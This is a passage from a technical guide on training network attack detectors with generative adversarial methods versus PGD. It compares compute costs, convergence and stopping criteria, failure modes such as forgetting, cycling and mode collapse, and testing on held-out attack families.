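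$$\max_{\phi'}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi')-\min_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(\theta',\phi)$$

Here $\theta$ is trained to lower $\mathcal{L}$ and $\phi$ to raise it. Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for deep networks, but developers can estimate the attacker's part by freezing the detector and training a new generator against it from scratch. If the detector catches 90% of the current generator's attacks but only 60% of the new one's, training has not converged, even if the losses look steady.

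Heusel and colleagues stopped training when the FID of their best models stopped falling, and some of their runs got worse if they continued. FID measures image quality, so a detector needs a different stopping criterion. At each evaluation, developers can set the detection threshold to give the permitted false positive rate, say 1%, and measure the detection rate separately on recorded attacks kept out of training, attacks from a newly trained generator, and a real attack family absent from training. The last test is necessary because Kong and Ramanan found that success against generated samples did not predict success against real outliers.

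Before training starts, the developers should set minimum detection rates for recorded attacks and for the new generator's attacks. Among the checkpoints that meet both minimums, they keep the one that detects the most attacks from the family left out of training. They stop training after ten evaluations in a row without improvement. Because the left-out family influenced the choice of detector, the final test needs a different family that was also left out of training.

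## How quickly training settles and what it costs

"Converges faster" can mean that one training method needs fewer updates, less computing time, or fewer attack samples than another to reach a given detection rate, or that its generator makes good samples sooner. These measures can rank two methods differently. Suppose method A reaches a 90% detection rate after 10,000 updates of 0.3 seconds each, and method B reaches it after 20,000 updates of 0.1 seconds each. A needs half as many updates, but it takes 50 minutes while B takes about 33.

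The number of attack samples matters most when developers have to run every attack. If a password-guessing session lasts 100 seconds, running 10,000 altered sessions one after another on a test server takes 11.6 days, so the networks' computing time hardly matters. The quality of generated samples is the least informative measure of the detector, because the detector may already catch everything that a good generator produces. The theoretical rates for alternating updates measure only the number of updates.

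### When a generator is cheaper than PGD

The usual computational argument for a generator is amortisation, which means doing the search once and reusing the result on many batches. Ten-step PGD needs about ten extra forward and backward passes through the detector for every batch. A trained generator needs only one forward pass per batch, but each update during its training sends a batch forward and backward through both the generator and the detector.

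A rough count shows when this pays off. Let a forward pass through the detector cost 1 unit. Carrying gradients back to the input costs about 1 more, and computing the gradients for the weights another 1. Let a forward pass through the generator cost $r$ units, so that a full generator pass in both directions costs $3r$. A detector update on one batch of unaltered inputs and one batch of altered attacks then costs 6 units with any method. Finding the altered attacks costs extra:

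$$\text{PGD with } k \text{ steps: } 2k,\qquad \text{generator with } m \text{ updates per detector update: } m(2+3r)+r$$

The generator is cheaper if

$$r<\frac{2(k-m)}{3m+1}$$

| Generator updates per detector update | Largest $r$ that beats 7-step PGD | Largest $r$ that beats 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 10 | None | None |

Even a tiny generator saves no compute over PGD once it needs as many updates as PGD needs steps, because each update includes the same forward and backward pass through the detector as a PGD step. If a detector needs five generator updates per round to withstand strong attacks, the generator must be smaller than the detector to save compute.

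Baytaş and Deb claim that their method has a lower time complexity than iterative attacks because its generator makes each perturbation in one step and doesn't use the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. But the generator learns from the classifier's internal features, so each generator update still requires a backward pass through most of the classifier.

Developers can also update the generator less often than the detector. With $r=1$ and one generator update for every ten detector updates, the search uses 1.5 units per batch, compared with 20 for ten-step PGD, but the detector mostly faces attacks designed for an earlier version of itself. At the extreme, developers can train the generator once and freeze it. If training takes 50,000 updates of 5 units each, it uses 250,000 units. Each later batch uses 19 fewer units than ten-step PGD, so the savings offset the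 training after about 13,200 batches, but by then the detector may have learned to catch everything the generator produces.

### What two published designs cost

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, gave an early version of the direct arrangement for image classifiers. Their generator receives the gradient of the classifier's probability for the correct class, $\Delta$, and turns it into a perturbation. It minimises

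$$F(x+G(\Delta))_y + c_g\lVert G(\Delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where $F(\cdot)_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $c_g$ sets the penalty on large changes. If $c_g$ is too low, the generator makes huge perturbations, and if it is too high, it makes none. The classifier trains on equal shares of original and altered images, with one generator update per classifier update.

Training with the generator took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method, a one-step attack. Based on the published layer sizes, the generator needs about 3.9 times as many multiplications as the classifier. A round takes about 27 units, including the gradients that the generator takes as input, compared with 8 for the fast gradient method. That ratio of 3.4 is consistent with the difference in training time. Ten-step PGD would take 26 units, so this generator saves no computation compared with it.

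Averaged over 50 runs, the method raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 77.5% to 80.3%, while the best fast gradient version reached 78.1%. Lee and colleagues also report better robustness, but they tested it only with fast gradient attacks, so they did not show that the extra training time improves resistance to PGD.

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, give the generator the image instead of the gradient. Both networks share one objective, which the classifier $D$ lowers and the generator raises:

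$$\min_{D}\max_{G}\;\sum_i L(D(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\sum_i L\big(D(x_i+\varepsilon G(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

When both networks were updated simultaneously, the classifier overpowered the generator, so the generator took five steps on each batch before the classifier was updated. On handwritten digits it took 25. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, so 25 steps require at least 50 passes per batch, however small the generator is. The ten-step PGD used for comparison requires 20.

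They give no timings for colour images either, but they list the layers. Assuming the usual two convolutions per residual block, the default generator needs at least 12 times as many multiplications as the classifier. A round then takes about 208 units of computation, eight times as much as ten-step PGD. Multiplications are only a rough guide to time, since graphics processors handle wide layers efficiently, but the gap is large.

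In a separate experiment, a narrower generator, with 8 filters in its first layer instead of 64, did just as well. The classifier trained against it got 33.6% of images right under PGD, compared with 33.4% for the classifier trained against the wider one. The narrow version takes about 20 units per round. Wang and Yu also penalise the size of the generator's gradient when they update the classifier, to keep the two networks from oscillating. This adds about 6 units, which brings the total level with ten-step PGD.

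The next table gives their main results on CIFAR10, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The last two columns use PGD attacks made on other classifiers and then transferred. Ensemble adversarial training, an alternative that needs less computation, takes its attacks from a fixed classifier trained beforehand and never updates them.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | PGD made on an undefended classifier | PGD made on a PGD-trained classifier |
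|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 1.3% | 22.9% | 75.1% |
| PGD | 75.3% | 41.2% | 74.2% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble | 87.2% | 11.4% | 85.2% | 67.4% |
| Generator | 91.1% | 44.3% | 79.5% | 74.0% |

The paper's text says PGD training had the best accuracy against PGD. That is true for the larger network tested, where PGD training reached 60.2% and the generator 49.6%, but not in this table. The generator's consistent advantage is on unaltered images. For a detector, that could mean fewer false alarms, though an image classifier's accuracy is only loosely comparable. The fixed ensemble did best against attacks made on an undefended classifier, so the alternating game was not always worth the computation.

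### Training that only looks settled

Wang and Yu warn that training can reach a point where small changes no longer help the generator, although a longer run of updates would. In their own experiments, for example, they froze the CIFAR10 classifier after 200,000 training iterations and trained a new generator of the same design against it. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 53.7%, while the same kind of generator reduced a PGD-trained classifier's accuracy only from 75.3% to 71.3%. The generator-trained classifier had therefore stopped training well short of an equilibrium, so the computation used up to that point doesn't measure how much is needed to reach one.

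Longer training may not close the gap. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, extended Wang and Yu's method to use two generators and compared 100, 200 and 300 passes through the training data. With more training, accuracy against the one-step attack rose but accuracy against PGD fell slightly, a decline that a developer testing only against the one-step attack would have missed. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the generator had narrowed to perturbations like those of the one-step attack.

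Zhao and colleagues' best generators received the sign of the classifier's gradient, which requires an extra pass but gives the search a starting direction. On the one image they plotted, the generator's perturbation was stronger than a one-step attack's and weaker than PGD's. They promise more efficient training in the abstract but report no training times.

### Rob-GAN's speed claim

In *Rob-GAN* (2019), Liu and Hsieh report a threefold to sevenfold speed-up, but this measures how quickly a GAN learns to make images. Their generator turns noise and a class label into an image. The discriminator classifies images and judges whether they are real. PGD alters the real images before the discriminator receives them.

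The proposed explanation is that a discriminator with steep slopes is easy to fool. The generator can succeed with tiny changes that don't improve image quality, which prolongs training. Training the discriminator on PGD-altered images flattens it around the data, so the generator has to change more to fool it. The supporting inequality sets a minimum size for a successful change in the generator's weights, but it doesn't limit the number of updates needed, so the evidence for the speed-up comes from the experiments.

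Those experiments plot the Inception score, a measure of the quality and variety of generated images, against passes through the training data. On 143 classes of ImageNet photographs at 64 pixels, Rob-GAN overtook SN-GAN, a strong image generator, within 25 passes. But each pass takes more computation because of the PGD search. If the search took ten steps, a discriminator update would rise from 6 units of computation to 26, up to 4.3 times as much. Training that needs a third as many passes could then take more computing time overall, and a sevenfold saving in passes could become as little as a 1.6-fold saving in time.

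The speed-up doesn't transfer directly to a detector trained in the direct arrangement, because the generator there has no samples to imitate. It might transfer to the augmentation arrangement, where developers could start training the detector earlier if the generator learned to imitate recorded attacks sooner. Liu and Hsieh did not measure how quickly the discriminator became robust.

PGD training protects the neighbourhoods of training images, but test images often lie outside them, and generated images help to fill the gaps. The results below compare the robustness of ordinary PGD training with that of the discriminator after further training as a pure classifier on real and generated images. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so 0.04 is about 5 on the 0–255 scale.

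| Images | Largest change | PGD training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | None | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.04 | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.08 | 23.6% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | None | 20.1% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.02 | 12.5% | 19.1% |

This benefit applies to new samples under a known kind of attack. It suggests that a generator may reduce the number of recorded samples a detector needs, but the generator adds to the full computation PGD already requires.

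### Single-step and "free" adversarial training

Training with a single-step gradient attack takes 2 units of computation per batch, less than training with any generator updated once per round. But single-step training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD, a multi-step attack, so developers who choose it should test the detector against a multi-step attack throughout training.

"Free" adversarial training avoids even the 2 units. An ordinary backward pass computes nearly everything needed for the gradient with respect to the input, so the method uses one pass to update both the detector's weights and the perturbation. It repeats each batch several times and carries the perturbation over between repeats. After eight repeats, the perturbation has had eight steps, though each was computed with slightly different weights. To keep total computation near that of ordinary training, developers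 divide the number of passes through the data by the number of repeats.

| Method | Units per detector update |
|---|---|
| "Free" adversarial training | 6 |
| Single-step attack | 8 |
| Generator, $r=1$, one update | 12 |
| Ten-step PGD | 26 |
| Generator, $r=1$, five updates | 32 |

These are costs per update, and a cheaper method may need more updates or never reach the required detection rate.

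### Measured times for a network detector

*Diff-DDoS* (Hussain, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports recent timings for a detector of denial-of-service attacks on a mobile network. Each input covers ten minutes of text, call and internet records from a 9 × 9 grid of cells in Milan, and the detector gives each cell an attack probability. All the attacks are synthetic because no labelled real attacks of this kind were available.

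They first trained detectors on crude attacks, such as multiplying the number of texts by 169.5. They then fitted a diffusion model to normal traffic and made subtler attacks by slightly altering its samples, for example multiplying the number of texts by 2 to 5. Finally, they used the current detector to steer the diffusion model towards samples with an attack score of 0.3, labelled these as attacks and retrained the detector. They did this for three rounds, with 100 new grids in each. The table gives F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5 for ResNet50, the larger of their two detectors. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct.

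| Attack | Crude attacks, before | Subtle attacks, before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text flooding | 100% | 0% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Silent calls | 99.7% | 7.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Internet signalling | 99.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three combined | 100% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the score for combined attacks then fell. The smaller detector got worse at silent calls, dropping from 52.6% before the rounds to 9.7% after them.

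On one RTX 4090 graphics card, the diffusion model took 1,296 seconds to train, and each round of guided generation and retraining took 21.7 seconds. CTGAN, a GAN for tabular data, trained in 62.5 seconds, about 21 times faster than the diffusion model. But CTGAN trained once, on normal traffic, and received no feedback from the detector, so the comparison measures how long the two models take to learn normal traffic, not how quickly a generator and a detector settle.

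PGD and the fast gradient method needed no generative model and altered 100 grids in about 0.01 seconds or less. CTGAN produced 100 samples in 0.007 seconds, which saves at most 0.003 seconds, so it would have to produce about two million samples to make up for its training time. The experiment used 300 per attack type. The choice of training method has little effect on how long the detector takes to run. ResNet50 took 43 milliseconds per grid, and a new grid arrives every ten minutes.

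At the 0.5 threshold, diffusion training scored 95.1% on combined attacks, while no other method exceeded 77.2%. It scored 80.4% on silent calls, slightly above PGD's 77.0%, but only 7.2% on text flooding, far below PGD's 66.8%. After Hussain and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each method, the gradient methods and diffusion training all reached 100% on text flooding, while CTGAN reached 47.3%. On silent calls, PGD scored 89.5% and diffusion training scored 90.5%.

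Several features of the test weaken these results. The test attacks came from the same diffusion model that supplied the training attacks, so the test favours diffusion training and doesn't test detection of unseen attack families. The paper also describes a single set of 40 attacked cells, chosen with a fixed random seed. A detector that flagged those 40 cells in every grid would catch all 6,720 attacked cells and raise 6,680 false alarms on the 167 normal grids. Its F1 score would be 66.8%, the same figure that recurs in the results for several methods. It would have learned where attacks occur in this dataset but couldn't tell whether one was under way. The comparison with separate thresholds can't reveal this problem because it uses only grids that contain attacks, on which the same detector would score 100%.

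Results also varied between evaluations. With the same default settings, diffusion training on combined attacks scored 92.8%, 95.1% and 66.8% in three of them, so differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence.

### Making a matched comparison

None of the papers above compares how long the same detector takes to reach a given detection rate when trained with a generator and when trained with PGD. Lee and colleagues timed their method only against a one-step attack, Liu and Hsieh counted passes through the data, and Hussain and colleagues timed the generative models separately from most of the detector training.

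Developers can compare the methods themselves by fixing the detector, the hardware and the false positive rate, then training with each method until the detector catches, say, 90% of a validation set of attacks that neither method produced. For each run, they should record the number of updates, the total time and the number of attacks executed. The total time should include any pretraining of the generator, checks that attacks still work, and tuning runs. Lee and colleagues warn that their method needs careful tuning, and trying five values of $c_g$ would take about five times as much training. Repeating each method with several random seeds will show whether a difference between methods is larger than the variation between runs.

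It makes sense to time PGD first when gradients can produce valid attacks directly, because PGD doesn't require training a generator first. A generator is most likely to save time when it is much smaller than the detector and PGD needs many steps.

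## Recognising and correcting failed training

When a detector catches more of its generator's attacks, either the detector has improved or the generator has got worse, and the training losses look the same in both cases. Suppose the detection rate on generated password-guessing sessions rises from 70% to 95%. The detector may have learned to recognise disguised guessing, or the generator may have stopped learning or begun to repeat one easily detected kind of attack.

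Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, illustrate the problem with an example in which two populations of programs evolve by playing rock-paper-scissors against each other. If one population plays paper too often, the other shifts to scissors, the first then shifts to rock, and so on. Each shift improves the score against the current opponent, but neither population gets better at the game. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of such scores over time "effectively meaningless".

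### Testing every generator against every detector

A better way to track progress is to save both networks at intervals and test every saved generator against every saved detector. The table below gives invented detection rates for three rounds, at a 1% false positive rate. In each round after the first, the generator trained against the previous round's detector, and the new detector then trained on that generator's attacks.

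| Generator | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slower guesses) | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| 2 (padded packets) | 30% | 91% | 55% |
| 3 (several source addresses) | 40% | 35% | 92% |

A training log contains only the diagonal, where detection seems to improve from 90% to 91% to 92%. The last column shows that detector 3 now misses 75% of slow guessing, so a fourth generator could return to that attack. If training had gone well, the last column might read 88%, 90% and 92%.

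The cells just left of the diagonal show whether the generator is still improving. Detector 2 caught only 35% of generator 3's attacks before detector 3 trained on them, so generator 3 had exposed a weakness in detector 2. If detector 2 had already caught 90%, the final 92% would be little evidence of progress.

Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, built such a matrix from 20 saved generators and 20 saved discriminators of one GAN trained on images of house numbers. They used it to rank the generators, and the average win rates tracked a standard measure of image quality. Each match included real images so that a discriminator could not win by labelling every image as generated. For attack detectors, holding the false positive rate constant similarly prevents a detector from winning by flagging everything as an attack.

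The matrix is practical even when attacks are slow to run, because each attack runs only once and every detector scores the same recordings. With 20 checkpoints and 100 attacks per generator, the test server runs 2,000 sessions. Olsson and colleagues showed that a chess-style rating system could rank the generators without matches between distant checkpoints. Developers of detectors should keep those matches, because they show whether late detectors have forgotten how to detect attacks from early generators.

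Averages over the matrix can hide important failures. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and ranks above one that beats 498, even if the second strategy beats the first. The lowest detection rate in each column is therefore worth recording as well as the mean. The matrix can also fail to show a lack of variety, since a generator with only one effective method may win most of its matches.

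All the networks in the matrix come from one training run, so they may share a blind spot. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes using opponents from a separate run as a validation set. The equivalent for a detector is to add a row to the matrix for a generator trained with a different random seed against a different detector.

Regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands in a large matrix, but Cartlidge and Bullock found no regular bands in 22 published plots of this kind. Eight plots showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern. Their own experiments showed that a tartan pattern can come from irregular cycling or from random drift. To tell these apart, developers can plot what the generators do, such as their average delay and padding. If delays lengthen each time the detectors get worse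 at catching slow attacks, the networks are cycling.

### Forgetting and cycling

Alternating updates can cause the two networks to circle an equilibrium. A related problem is that the detector can forget earlier attacks, because each of its updates uses only attacks from the current generator.

In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) demonstrated catastrophic forgetting on points in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified generated samples from iteration 3,000 as real, and the generator moved around the circle indefinitely. They also repeatedly scored a fixed set of generated digits between iterations 10,000 and 200,000. An ordinary GAN's discriminator gave the same image seemingly random scores. With a zero-centred gradient penalty on points between real and generated samples, the scores stayed below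 0.5, correctly classifying the digits as generated.

These were small, fully connected networks trained without momentum, and a convolutional network trained on faces forgot less. But the test is easy to repeat by saving 1,000 attacks from each round and plotting every later detector's detection rate on them. It is worth doing because Hussain and colleagues' smaller detector got much worse at detecting silent calls as training went on.

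A one-dimensional example shows why old samples help. All the real data are at 0, and the current generated sample is at 1. Thanh-Tung and Tran prove that the best discriminator with one hidden layer then gives scores that never rise from left to right. An old generated sample at −1 therefore scores at least as high as the real data, so the generator can move left past 0. When they added one old sample on the opposite side of 0 from the current one, the discriminator's score peaked at 0 and the generator nearly stopped oscillating.

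Replay applies this idea to whole batches. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) used a generator to make computer-drawn eyes look real. For each discriminator update, they took half the generated images from the current generator and half from a buffer of earlier images. They then replaced randomly chosen images in the buffer with the new ones.

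A separate network that learned gaze direction from the generated images had a mean error of 7.8° with replay and 12.2° without it. Training on the original drawings gave 11.2°, so without replay the generated images were worse training data than the drawings. This is good evidence that replay improves the generator's images, but Shrivastava and colleagues did not measure whether the discriminator became a better detector.

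A buffer of this kind loses old samples quickly. If it holds 10,000 samples and each update replaces 50, a sample has a 99.5% chance of surviving one update. Half the samples are gone after about 140 updates, and over 99% after 1,000. Developers who want the buffer to cover the whole of training should keep a fixed number of attacks from every round.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, protect the discriminator's weights instead of storing samples. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

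$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\bar\theta_i$ is an average of its earlier values, and $S_i$ measures how strongly it affected the earlier losses. The penalty holds important weights in place and lets the others change. Older rounds gradually count for less, because otherwise the penalty could keep the discriminator close to an early, poor version.

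On eight clusters of points, the penalty raised the Inception score from 2.84 to 7.67, close to the real data's 7.87, and slowed training by 16%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the FID from 41.4 to 34.8 for DCGAN, but only from 30.2 to 29.7 for WGAN-GP, which already has a gradient penalty. These scores also measure the generator's output. To test forgetting directly, Liang and colleagues trained a discriminator on successive sets of generated digits. Its accuracy on each earlier set dropped sharply, and the penalty reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

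### Mode collapse

In the direct arrangement, a generator can lower its loss by turning every seed into whichever attack the current detector misses most often. If the detector misses 70% of slow sessions but only 40% of padded ones, slow sessions reduce the loss more. Some drop in variety within a round is therefore normal. It becomes a fault when the detector trains almost entirely on one kind of attack and stops recognising the others, or when the generator keeps producing the same attack after the detector has learned to detect it.

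The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (2023) notes that mode collapse and forgetting make each other worse. Thanh-Tung and Tran explain that this happens because, when all the generated samples sit in one small region, the discriminator can separate them from distant real samples without learning useful features. Its gradients then push all the generated samples in the same direction, so they stay together.

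To check for collapse, give the generator 1,000 varied seeds, group its outputs by tool settings, and calculate the effective number of groups:

$$N=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of outputs in group $i$. Five equally common groups give $N=5$. If 90% of the attacks fall in one group and 10% in another, $N$ is about 1.4. A low value in one round matters less than a low value across the last ten rounds combined.

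The first remedy is to add noise to the generator's input and include a term in its training objective that rewards varied outputs. A stronger gradient penalty can also help. In Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiments on digits, a penalty weight of 10 left mild collapse, which they attribute to scores that peaked too sharply at the training images. A weight of 100 gave wider peaks and more varied digits. Because a strong penalty also flattens slopes that a detector needs, developers should try the variety term first.

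### Vanishing generator gradients

A generator can also stop learning because the detector rejects all its attacks so confidently that small changes make no difference. Cartlidge and Bullock describe a similar failure in evolution, called disengagement, in which one side gets so far ahead that selection can no longer distinguish better opponents from worse ones.

The generator's loss of $-\log(1-D)$ avoids slow learning only if the detector's raw score changes when the attack does. Thanh-Tung and Tran found large flat regions in the output of fully connected discriminators, but not of convolutional ones. They plotted probabilities, which flatten near 0 and 1 even when the raw score doesn't, so their plots may exaggerate the problem. To detect it, developers should log the gradient of the raw score with respect to the attack.

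A detection rate near 100% and a generator that barely changes could also mean that the detector catches everything in the search space. One can test this by freezing the detector and making random valid changes to recorded attacks. If 8% of these evade the detector while the generator's attacks never do, the generator is stuck. If the random changes also fail, training a new generator from an earlier checkpoint is a further check to make before concluding that the detector is strong.

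If the generator is stuck, you can pause the detector's updates and train the generator against an earlier detector that it can sometimes fool, then return to the current one. If the problem comes back, you can lower the detector's learning rate or add a small gradient penalty. If the score is completely flat, the generator needs a search without gradients, such as random mutation, to find its first successful attacks.

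### Generated attacks that no longer work

The easiest way for a generator to make an attack look benign is often to make it harmless, so the training set gradually fills with harmless samples labelled as attacks. This label drift differs from the kind in *FARM*.

Suppose a harmless kind of session makes up 1% of benign traffic and never occurs among recorded attacks, but now makes up 10% of generated attacks. When generated and recorded attacks have equal weight, the best detector gives these sessions an attack probability of 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or 0.91. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags all of them, so these sessions alone use up a false positive allowance of 1%.

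When the generator produces broken attacks that evade the detector, the logs show its success rate rising. The detector's loss on generated attacks stops falling, while its loss on recorded attacks stays low. A generator that has learned to disguise working attacks could produce the same pattern, so the only reliable test is to run the attacks. If 100 randomly chosen attacks all work, the share of broken ones is probably below 3%, because if 3% were broken, a sample of that size would contain none of them only about 5% of the time.

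Shrivastava and colleagues faced the same risk when they made images of eyes more realistic, because an altered image is useless for training if the eye no longer looks in the direction its label gives. They penalised changes to the pixels, then checked the results by marking the pupil by hand in 100 original and altered images. The pupil had moved by an average of 1.1 pixels in an eye 55 pixels wide. Penalising the size of changes is less dependable for attacks, because changing one byte can break a program.

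When too many attacks fail the check, developers should return to the last checkpoint that passed and strengthen the validity penalty or tighten the limits. They should also delete the broken attacks, and must remove them from the replay buffer so that the detector doesn't keep training on them.

### Rising false positives

The false positive rate can rise because all the scores have shifted or because the detector has become worse at separating attacks from benign inputs. Suppose a detector had a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate, and later has rates of 4% and 95% at the same threshold. Developers can tell which has happened by raising the threshold until the false positive rate is back at 1%. If the detection rate returns to 90%, only the scores have shifted, and the new threshold solves the problem. If it falls to 70%, the detector has become worse at separating attacks from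 benign inputs.

When a detector starts flagging benign inputs that it previously accepted, developers can compare those inputs with the generated attacks. If the two look alike, they can then check whether the attacks still work. Attacks that don't work need to be removed. If the attacks do work, the search space overlaps with normal behaviour, and developers can narrow it, give generated attacks less weight, or add a feature that separates attacks from benign inputs.

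If the flagged inputs don't resemble current attacks, the detector may have forgotten benign inputs far from the region where it has been training. Thanh-Tung and Tran tried to fix the equivalent problem in GANs by multiplying the loss on real samples by 10. On CIFAR-10, this raised the mean Inception score over ten runs from 2.05 to 3.38 and reduced the standard deviation from 0.91 to 0.08. Adding a gradient penalty as well gave a lower score of 3.04.

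If a detector raises too many false alarms, benign inputs can be given more weight in training. This also lowers the scores the detector gives to attacks, so the threshold must be reset before any comparison. Adding more varied benign data may work better if the training set contains few examples of the inputs that cause the false alarms.

### Swings between checkpoints

*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied how a one-class detector's performance varies between training checkpoints. The generator reconstructs normal images from noisy copies, and the discriminator learns to tell real images from reconstructions. At test time, the discriminator's score for an image's reconstruction is the anomaly score. On Ped2, a set of videos in which pedestrians are normal and bicycles, skateboards and vehicles are anomalies, the AUROC fluctuated substantially even between consecutive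 passes through the training data.

Their remedy is a second phase of training in which only the discriminator changes. It learns to separate good reconstructions from bad ones:

- The good examples are real images and reconstructions by the current generator.
- The bad examples are reconstructions by a generator saved after the first pass through the data, and artificial anomalies. To make an artificial anomaly, they average two of the old generator's images and pass the result through the current generator.

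After 75 updates, the AUROC was 0.981, compared with 0.929 for the ordinary GAN. Starting the second phase from different checkpoints gave similar results, and training for longer did not make them worse. The table shows how the result depended on the bad examples used in the second phase, with the good examples kept the same.

| Bad examples in the second phase | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No second phase | 0.929 |
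| Old reconstructions | 0.951 |
| Artificial anomalies | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.981 |
| Both, without passing the anomalies through the current generator | 0.885 |

Used alone, the old generator's direct output therefore accounts for less than half of the gain, and a poor choice of artificial anomalies made the detector worse than having no second phase. Differences of 2 points may not be meaningful. Adding old reconstructions to the artificial anomalies improved the AUROC by 0.022, even though the reconstructions had a default weight of only 0.001 in the loss.

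Training probably stabilises in the second phase because both generators are frozen, which gives the discriminator a fixed task. Developers of attack detectors can do something similar by ending the alternating updates, freezing a selection of saved generators, and finishing with ordinary training on the attacks those generators produce. The evidence for this comes from images and video, not attacks. The finished detector also still needs testing against a newly trained generator.

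Some swings in detection rate between checkpoints come from the measurement. If a validation set has 1,000 benign inputs, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on about ten of them. Before changing the training, developers should compare the same checkpoints on a second validation set. If the swings don't recur there, the validation sets are too small.

### Replay, several generators and mixtures

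Replay, training several generators and using mixtures of saved generators all widen the range of attacks in each batch, but they correct different faults. A round with one generator the size of the detector takes as much computation as 12 forward passes through the detector. Training three such generators and dividing the batch between them takes as much as 22.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | Extra cost |
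|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored attacks | Forgetting and cycling | Collapse of the current generator | Storage, and fewer new attacks per batch |
| Several generators trained together | Mode collapse, if a loss term keeps them different | Forgetting, if all of them abandon an old attack | About 10 units per round for three |
| Mixture of saved generators | Forgetting and cycling, with fresh samples of old attacks | Gaps that no saved generator has found | Stored weights, validity checks and regular matrix tests |

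Replay is the best starting point because it takes little compute and reuses attacks that have already passed the validity check. But Thanh-Tung and Tran point out that the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so a few thousand stored attacks may not represent an earlier round. When they don't, a mixture is better because a saved generator can produce unlimited new samples.

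Extra generators are worth adding mainly when one generator keeps collapsing despite a variety term. They don't guarantee variety, since Zhao and colleagues trained with two and still suspected that the generated attacks had become less varied.

Developers can use the matrix to set the proportions of a mixture of old and current attacks. In the example, detector 3 misses 75% of generator 1's attacks and 45% of generator 2's. If half the generated batch comes from the current generator, dividing the other half in the ratio 75 to 45 gives generator 1 about 31% of the batch and generator 2 about 19%. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes a concern that too many old opponents bias training towards the past and weaken the pressure to beat current ones. Developers should therefore reduce the share of old attacks once the detector catches them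 again.

### Signs and first actions

| Sign | Likely fault | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Late detectors miss early generators' attacks | Forgetting | Replay attacks from every round |
| Generators return to old tricks as detectors lose the ability to catch them | Cycling | Replay, then a mixture of saved generators |
| Outputs from varied seeds are nearly identical over many rounds | Mode collapse | Add input noise and a variety term |
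| Detection is near 100%, the generator barely changes, and random changes evade the detector | Vanishing gradient | Pause the detector and train the generator against an earlier one |
| Loss on generated attacks stays high while loss on recorded attacks is low | Broken attacks, or a good disguise | Run 100 generated attacks |
| False positives rise, but detection is unchanged after resetting the threshold | Shifted scores | Keep the new threshold |
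| False positives rise, and detection falls after resetting the threshold | Overlap with benign inputs, or forgotten benign inputs | Compare the false alarms with generated attacks |
| Results swing between checkpoints on two validation sets | Unstable training | Freeze the saved generators and finish with ordinary training |
| Results swing on only one validation set | Too little validation data | Enlarge the validation set |

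## Testing on attacks left out of training

The final test of a detector should use attacks and attackers that had no influence on it, not even on the choice of checkpoint.

### The test in order

1. Choose several whole attack families and remove every sample of them. Do this before selecting features, scaling the data, fitting the generator or tuning any settings.
2. Train the detector on the remaining data and set its threshold on benign validation data alone, for example at the score that 1% of benign inputs exceed.
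3. Measure the detection rate on each held-out family separately, and measure the false positive rate again on benign inputs that did not help to set the threshold.
4. Train the same detector again with the same number of extra attacks, but make them without a generator, for example by changing recorded attacks at random within the same limits. Compare the two detectors at the same false positive rate.
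5. Freeze the detector and train a new attacker against it.

Developers select features after setting aside the held-out attack family because selecting them earlier can leak information about that family. Suppose they rank 80 traffic features by how well each separates attacks from benign connections, and the number of failed logins makes the final list only because it helps identify password guessing. If they then remove password guessing from the training data and retrain, the detector still has the feature it needs to catch those attacks. Developers facing a new attack would not have known to keep that feature.

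*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* likewise states that generators must be fitted after the data is split into training and test sets. A generator that has learned from the test attacks can put near-copies of them into the training set. The test attacks must also come from a separate source, and those used by Hussain and colleagues did not.

A test that leaves one attack family out of training should leave out closely related families too. Zaro's test on distributed denial-of-service attacks would have been harder if he had also removed ordinary denial-of-service attacks from the training set.

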